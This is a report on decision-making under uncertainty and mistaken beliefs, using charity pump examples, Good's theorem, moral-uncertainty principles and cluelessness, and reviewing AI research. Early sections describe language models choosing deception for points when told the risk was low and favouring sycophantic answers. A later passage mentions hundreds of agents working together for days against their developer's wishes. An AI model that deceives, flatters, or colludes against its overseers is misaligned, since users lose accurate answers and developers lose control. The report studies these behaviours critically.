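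Xu and colleagues tested six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, in more than 30,000 trials. In the sycophancy experiment, they tried 100 combinations of approval rates. For each combination, a model made 50 choices in a row while seeing its ten latest results, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They were nearly always honest when only honesty had a high approval rate, varied widely when both options did, and switched most often when both had low rates.

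A second experiment gave the models a choice between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it failed. If *q* is the chance of failure, deception is worth 100 − 200*q* on average, so it beats honesty only when *q* is below 0.45. The researchers told some models to believe that the risk was very low (for example, at most 10%) and others that it was very high (at least 90%). The first group chose deception almost every time, even when it was almost certain to fail, and the second group almost never chose it, even when it carried no risk.

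Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should shape what an AI system can believe, not just what it is rewarded for. The experiments don't support this very firmly. A model that ignores its losses after being told to think the risk is low may simply be following the instruction. The games were also tiny, and the models learned only from text in their prompts, without any change to their weights, so we don't know whether beliefs acquired in training would be as hard to change.

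Neither agent meant well. One wanted approval and the other wanted points, regardless of who got hurt. Like a poisoner who mistakes sugar for poison, the agent that avoided deception because it wrongly expected to fail is harmless only as long as its mistake lasts. But the sycophancy model also applies to well-meaning agents. An agent that wanted users to recover from an illness, but had the same false belief that two treatments must be opposites, could get stuck on the worse treatment in the same way.

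### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An AI system that gets stuck like that makes the same mistake every time. Others fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of error models make, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 1. (For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent measure based on probabilities.)

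Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty only partly explains this. Long attempts were about as accurate as short attempts at the same question, but much less consistent.

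Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model improves, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 10 to 4 while incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias, as the researchers confirmed with up to 32 answers. But averaging doesn't help when an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's files.

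Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be fairly good news, since random error alone can't push accuracy below one half. However, their measure doesn't distinguish a bad goal from a false belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time is probably just wrong about chemistry. They also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training goals were about right. They say that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, the bias from that goal could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

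The models they tested are also more than a year old. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of newer agents worked together for days on something their developer didn't want, which doesn't look much like a random accident. This is the kind of failure they thought less likely, though one incident can't disprove a trend.

### Can an aligned system do harm?

Großmann argues that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm. Judging an action by its consequences requires an accurate world model, and he thinks nobody can have one in an open and changing society. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company with the seemingly harmless task of improving how a protein binds to its target. A dangerous germ that relies on a very similar interaction may already exist unnoticed, in which case the same work could help someone make the germ more harmful.

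He also describes research by Ensign and colleagues on software that decides where to send police. Suppose two districts have equal crime and the software sends every patrol to the one with more recorded crime. Police record crimes only where they patrol, so the district that is ahead on the first day stays ahead, and the records seem to confirm the software's choice. This can happen even if nobody meant any harm and every recorded crime is real.

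Agents that are individually aligned can also act badly as a group. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that such studies don't show that the individual models were perfectly aligned.

Großmann does not call a system misaligned just because its actions turned out badly. If an AI system had invented today's leading type of language model in 2000, he says, we could reasonably have called it aligned, whatever harm followed decades later. By the same reasoning, the heart doctors' prescriptions were right on the evidence they had.

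A defender of alignment can accept nearly all of this. Christiano never claimed that a system trying to help will succeed, and human doctors and governments lack perfect world models too. A system with bad aims would be just as ignorant about germs and police records, and would not try to find out. An aligned one would at least try to look for side effects, warn its operators and stop when they asked. On this view, alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, which it can do without preventing every harm.

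Großmann answers that this assumes we can tell in advance which effects will be catastrophic. He adds that rare failures accumulate. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. That is a good reason to monitor AI systems after release and hold the people who deploy them responsible, as he recommends. It doesn't make alignment less valuable, and he agrees that alignment research is useful. His argument works best against the idea that developers could solve alignment once, certify their systems and then safely stop checking them.

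## What should a well-meaning person do who may be mistaken?

Suppose a charity wants to replace every hand pump in a district with a new kind. If the new pumps suit the district, its people will be 10 units better off. If they don't, people will be 40 units worse off, because the old pumps will be gone. Keeping the old pumps changes nothing. The staff think the new pumps will suit the district, and there is a 70% chance that they are right.

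They still shouldn't replace the pumps, because doing so is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 on average, or −5. More generally, suppose someone has a probability *p* of being right, gains *G* if they are right and loses *L* if they are wrong. Acting is then worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Doing nothing is worth zero, so they should act only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

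For the charity, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%. If the gain and the loss were equal, it would be 50%. If the loss were 99 times the gain, the staff would have to be 99% sure.

The charity could also try the new pumps in one village first. Suppose this pilot costs 1 unit and shows for certain whether the pumps suit the district. There is a 70% chance that the staff will learn that the pumps work and go on to gain 10 units. Otherwise, they will keep the old ones. The pilot's expected value is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units.

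| Chance that the new pumps suit the district | Replace them all now | Keep the old ones | Run the pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −15 | 0 | 4 |
| 70% | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 0 | 8.9 |

The pilot is the best choice whenever the chance is between 10% and 97.5%. Real pilots are sometimes wrong, which makes them less valuable. At a 70% chance, a pilot that is right 90% of the time is worth 4.1, and one that is right less than about 68% of the time isn't worth running.

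### Can free information do harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates their beliefs correctly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let *e* be a possible result of looking, *P*(*e*) its probability, and *U*(*a*) the value of an act *a*. Good's result is that

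Σₑ *P*(*e*) maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *P*(*e*) E[*U*(*a*) | *e*].

Someone who sees the result before acting can pick the best act for that result. They can also ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so they can't expect to do worse than if they hadn't looked. They can expect to do better if at least one result would change their mind. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 2022) extends the proof to people who learn things without becoming certain of them, such as what they saw in poor light.

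In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that getting the information doesn't itself change how the acts turn out. A tightrope walker halfway across may do better not to find out how far she could fall, because knowing would make her legs shake.

A misspecified model causes a different problem, because it can make even free evidence harmful. Suppose the charity's pilot is free, and the staff judge it by asking the villagers whether they like the new pump. The staff think the villagers' answers are right 90% of the time, but the villagers would politely praise anything a visitor had given them. Without the pilot, the staff would have kept the old pumps and lost nothing. After hearing the praise, they become about 95% sure that the new pump is better and replace every pump in the district, a decision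 worth −5 on average.

Good's theorem still holds for the staff's own beliefs, under which the pilot was worth 5.1. But the staff never considered that people might praise a pump they disliked, so the free information did harm. Further pilots of the same kind would only make them more confident. They would do better to measure how much water each pump delivered and compare the amounts with those in villages that had kept their old pumps.

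### Ways to catch a mistake

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should reform society piecemeal instead of rebuilding it from a blueprint. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what they expected, and corrects what went wrong. If planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

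Acting in small steps exposes false beliefs about what an act will do, as long as the results appear soon. Software companies work this way because they can try a change on a few users and withdraw it within hours. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved what they were meant to improve. Without the tests, Microsoft would presumably have released many of the others to all its users.

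Some changes don't work in small steps, though. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in 1967, because switching only some of the cars first would have caused collisions. A small step may also be impossible to undo, as the release of rabbits in Australia was.

Outside review catches mistakes that people have a reason to overlook, like those of Clifford's shipowner. Outside laboratories caught weak vaccine during the smallpox campaign, but the PlayPump's promoters carried on despite UNICEF's criticism. A reviewer therefore needs the power to stop a project, or the attention of someone who has that power. Reviewers also must not share the mistake. Most doctors in early 1849, for example, would have approved of flushing London's sewers.

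People who have put years into a plan tend to explain away bad results. This is harder to do if they decided beforehand what would count as failure. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published in 1992, people who set a minimum target in advance put less extra money into a losing product. In the heart-drug trial, an independent board monitored deaths and had the two drugs withdrawn from the trial in April 1989. Doctors outside the trial were prescribing the same drugs, but nobody was counting how many of their patients died. But a stopping condition is only useful if it measures the right thing. Chadwick's commission, for example, could have met a strict monthly target for cubic yards of deposit removed without learning whether its work was doing harm.

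Deferring to a group protects against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member acts alone even though the others think it unwise. Some evidence suggests that groups also judge better than individuals. For example, the academics' average forecast of the typing experiment was accurate. However, a group can outvote the one person who has noticed what the others missed, as London's doctors would have outvoted Snow in 1849.

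### When the doubt is about right and wrong

The charity knew how much harm it would do if it was wrong, but people are sometimes unsure whether an act would be seriously wrong at all. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, describes Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. He makes a reasonable effort to find out whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make this wrong, and still doesn't know. He has other food that he would enjoy, but he likes the taste of pork, so he kills the pig.

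Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame, even though his ignorance isn't his fault. Guerrero defends the principle that if you know that you don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, you are blameworthy for killing it unless you believe something of substantial moral significance compels you to. Douglas would be to blame even if pigs turned out not to matter morally, just as someone who demolishes a building without checking inside is to blame even if it was empty. Guerrero asks us to imagine aliens who can't tell whether human beings matter morally. We would want them to refrain from killing us, and we would think they ought to.

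Guerrero uses numbers to illustrate one way of applying the principle. If there is a 50% chance that killing the pig is wrong, and the wrong would count as −100 points, Douglas needs more than 50 points of benefit to justify it. If he were 95% sure that pigs didn't matter, he would need just over 5. Guerrero doesn't favour this version, because people rarely have such precise figures. He prefers to ask whether they believe they have decisive moral reason to go ahead.

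The obvious objection is that we are hardly ever certain. A woman who is 95% sure that trees don't matter morally still doesn't know it, so the principle seems to forbid her from buying a wooden table. Guerrero considers restricting the principle to people who are less than, say, 80% sure, but no single cut-off will suit every case. A driver who was 90% sure of getting to the shops without killing anyone would pass an 80% test but still shouldn't drive. The threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) is close to 1 in this case, because a trip to the shops is worth very little compared with a life. Calculations like this are harder to do without than Guerrero suggests.

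His principle also can't help people who have no doubts. Douglas knew that he didn't know, but Chadwick thought he did.

### Doing nothing also has a cost

Guerrero suggests similar principles for other acts. One is that if you know that you don't know whether invading a country will do more harm than good, you are to blame for invading unless something of substantial moral significance compels you to. Yet staying out may allow a massacre to continue. Caution is easy for Douglas because he can eat something else, but in the miners case the cautious choice lets one miner die.

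The threshold can take this into account. If doing nothing costs *C*, acting beats it whenever

*p* > (*L* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the old hand pumps are wearing out, and keeping them would leave the district 15 units worse off. The threshold falls from 80% to 50%, so if the charity has a 70% chance of being right, replacing the pumps is now better than leaving them alone. The pilot is still better, with an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 − 1 = 1.5 units. But if waiting for the results would harm people by more than 6.5 units, the charity should skip the pilot and replace the pumps at once.

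This answers the complaint that caution ignores the harm of not acting, but somebody still has to estimate *C*, and their beliefs about what would happen if they did nothing may be as mistaken as the rest of their model. Doctors who kept telling parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts after 1970 probably felt that leaving established advice unchanged was the safe choice, but thousands of babies died.

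### Who estimates the odds?

The person who may be mistaken also estimates *p*, so that estimate may be wrong too. If the charity's staff believe they are 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 70%, they will expect replacing the pumps to gain 5 units, but on average it will lose 5.

A well-meaning person could start from how often similar projects have worked, and then discount their own estimate as the careful doctor did. Since most crime-prevention programmes have no clear effect, someone with a new idea for preventing crime should probably not start with an estimate of 90%. This makes *p* depend less on how confident people feel. But they still have to decide which projects count as similar, and an enthusiast can always say that their own project is different.

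A cheap pilot helps more, because the staff don't need to know *p* very accurately to see that it is worth running. Overconfident staff may still skip it, since anyone who feels 99% sure will calculate that replacing the pumps now is slightly better. They would be safer with a fixed rule of always running the pilot. Whatever the true chance, the rule leaves them at most 1 unit worse off than the better of acting now and doing nothing. If they feel 99% sure but the chance is really 70%, it saves them 11 units compared with replacing the pumps now. The rule can't help with decisions that can't be tried out first, such as whether to go to war.

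### Does anyone know what will follow?

So far this report has counted only the effects that somebody could foresee. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that foreseeable effects are a tiny part of what our actions cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument. Many actions affect which people will exist. Delaying a couple by a few seconds can change which child they conceive, and everything that child and its descendants do follows partly from the delay. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

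Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the problem isn't only for consequentialists. She also rejects the idea that the later effects cancel out. Suppose an act does 1 unit of foreseeable good and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The later effects typically add up to about 80 units one way or the other, so the act turns out better overall only about 50.4% of the time. In the two-option model, that would make the correlation between good intentions and total results less than 0.01.

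But the act is still worth doing, because the later effects are as likely to help as to harm, so they average zero and leave the expected value at 1. The MIT notes add that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

Lenman objects that this reply relies on a *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Applied carelessly, the principle gives contradictory answers. If you know only that a book has a plain cover, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves accepts this but thinks some restricted version must be true, because without one we couldn't draw conclusions from medical trials either. In cases like the couple's, for every story in which delaying them leads to a disaster,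 there is an equally plausible one in which not delaying them does.

Greaves finds other cases much harder. Charity evaluators recommend malaria nets mainly because they prevent young children's deaths. Saving those children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health care may also make governments less inclined to provide it themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so indifference doesn't apply, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*.

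A range of estimates can represent this uncertainty. Suppose a donor thinks the nets' direct benefit is 1 unit and the indirect effects could reasonably be worth anything from −5 to +8 on average. The total then lies between −4 and +9, and the donor can't say whether giving is better than keeping the money. Looking for more evidence may not be a safe solution, because *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise beliefs, at least on the existing theories of how they should decide.

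Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks the worry is manageable for people trying to do good in the near future. He is more worried about attempts to shape the distant future, which are hard to predict and prone to backfire. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose basing decisions only on the effects we aren't clueless about, which would favour saving children now. The main objection is that their method can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author, also doubts that the best versions of the method will give much guidance, because malaria nets seem likely to help some people in the far future and harm others.

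The dispute is still open. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports on a contest that drew 76 essays replying to the cluelessness argument. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that people with a range of estimates can at least rule out options that aren't best on any of those estimates. The judges liked the idea but said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Their response is weak evidence for the cluelessness argument, though, because DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, had written the version that entrants were attacking.

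Greaves herself notes that everyday choices, such as whether to have children or which job to take, have the same structure, and most people make them without much distress. The donor also can't avoid the problem by keeping the money. The deaths of children who would otherwise have lived also change the population, what governments do and who meets whom, with effects that nobody can foresee.
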